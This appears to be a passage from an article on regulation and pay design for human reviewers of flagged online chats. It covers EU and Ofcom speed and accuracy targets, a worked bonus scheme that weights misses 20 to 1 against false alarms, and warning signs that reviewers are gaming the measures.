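Regulators have often concentrated on speed. Companies that sign the EU's revised code of conduct on hate speech, from January 2025, commit to reviewing within 24 hours at least two thirds of the hate speech notices they get from monitoring organisations. Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, also covers accuracy. Its codes of practice on illegal content, in force since March 2025, expect large services, and smaller ones with several kinds of risk, to set targets for how quickly they act and how accurate their decisions are. A provider should weigh speed against accuracy when setting these targets, and must then track its performance. Providers can meet their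 legal duties in other ways, but following the codes counts as compliance.

Ofcom lets providers choose their own figures and does not ask for separate targets for misses and false alarms. When real cases are rare, overall accuracy can be high despite a high miss rate, so a provider would do better to set a target for each kind of error. It can also meet an organisation-wide speed target by hiring enough reviewers and putting urgent flags first, without imposing the target on each reviewer. If it does turn the target into a personal quota, the 72-second calculation applies.

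### A scheme for a team of ten

Suppose ten people each review about 40 chats a day, 10% of the flags are real, and the organisation has decided that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Full pay is $4,000 a month. The amounts below are examples, and none of the studies tested the scheme as a whole.

| Element | Monthly amount | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay, by the hour, with no item quota | $3,600 | Inferred from Holmström and Milgrom's theory and the time arithmetic |
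| Individual part for process | Up to $160 | Partly tested: forecasters judged on both process and results kept their accuracy, but nobody has tried it on flag reviewers |
| Team part for both kinds of error, weighted 20 to 1 | Up to $240 | Weighting tested on individuals in laboratory tasks; paying it to a team is inferred |
| No individual penalty for a single outcome | None | Inferred from how police and judges reacted to blame |

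Base pay is 90% of total pay because much of the work is hard to observe. The lead manages speed through staffing and the order of the queue.

For the individual part, someone outside the team randomly selects 10 escalations and 10 dismissals by each reviewer every quarter and checks them without seeing the outcomes. The four checks are whether the reviewer opened the whole conversation, cited a fact from it, gave a probability, and either followed the rule or explained the exception. A reviewer who passes 72 of the 80 checks gets 90% of the individual part, or $144 a month. There is no cut-off, so each failed check costs $2 a month. Reviewers know the four checks in advance, unlike the participants whose questioning a machine would later imitate.

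The team part of pay is based on the team's errors, because ten people together see about 750 seeded real cases a quarter, while one person sees too few for a fair score. The team measures its miss rate on those seeded cases and its false alarm rate on investigations and seeded harmless items. It calculates its harm per 1,000 flags as the number of false alarms plus 20 times the number of misses, always assuming 100 real cases so that a quarter with more threats doesn't count against anyone. If it starts with a 20% miss rate and a 20% false alarm rate, it has 20 misses and 180 false alarms, so its harm is 180 + 20 × 20, or 580.

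Each person earns $120 a month if harm matches that figure. The payment rises by $4 for each 1% drop in harm and falls by $4 for each 1% increase, within a range of $0 to $240. If the miss rate falls to 15% and the false alarm rate rises to 24%, the harm is 516, which is 11% lower, and each person earns $164. Chance variation in the seeds alone would typically move the payment by about $20 in either direction.

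The team could earn about $48 of this by moving to the threshold that suits a ratio of 20, which would cut the harm from 580 to about 510. It can earn more only by getting better at telling real cases from harmless ones. The incentive on each person is deliberately weak. A reviewer who cuts their miss rate from 20% to 10% raises everyone's pay, including their own, by about $14 a month. Some people may coast on their colleagues' work, but colleagues also gain from helping a struggling reviewer, and nobody gains from hiding a hard case.

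If one dismissed flag ends in harm, the reviewer's pay should not change. The case goes to an incident review, and a reviewer who deliberately skipped reading the conversation faces the normal disciplinary process. A reviewer who happened to get a flag that led to a dramatic success should not receive a special payment either.

The team should publish its scores for two quarters before any money depends on them. If errors fall in that time, feedback may be enough, and the organisation can leave out the team-based part of pay. The organisation also needs to set a new baseline whenever the model or the rules change. The lead's own bonus should not depend on speed or on only one kind of error, or the lead will pass that pressure on to the reviewers.

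### Signs of gaming

No scheme is proof against people who learn what it measures. The person who runs this one should look out for the following:

- Scores on seeded cases improve while random re-reading finds as many misses as before. Reviewers may have learned to recognise the seeds or may be warning each other.
- Process scores rise, errors of both kinds stay the same, and the notes start to repeat stock phrases.
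- The time spent on each chat bunches just above whatever the log counts as having read it.
- Reviewers record a first judgement, then change it to match the model nearly every time.
- Escalations or dismissals jump in the last weeks of a quarter.
- Difficult flags sit unclaimed, or pass from one reviewer to another, while easy ones go quickly.
- Staff invent a new category, such as "for information", that sends a flag onwards without counting as an escalation.

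Most of these can have an innocent cause, such as a new template for notes or a sudden wave of one type of scam. The lead should ask the reviewers first, since they usually know which measures are easiest to game. If they are gaming a measure, changing it will probably do more good than punishing them.
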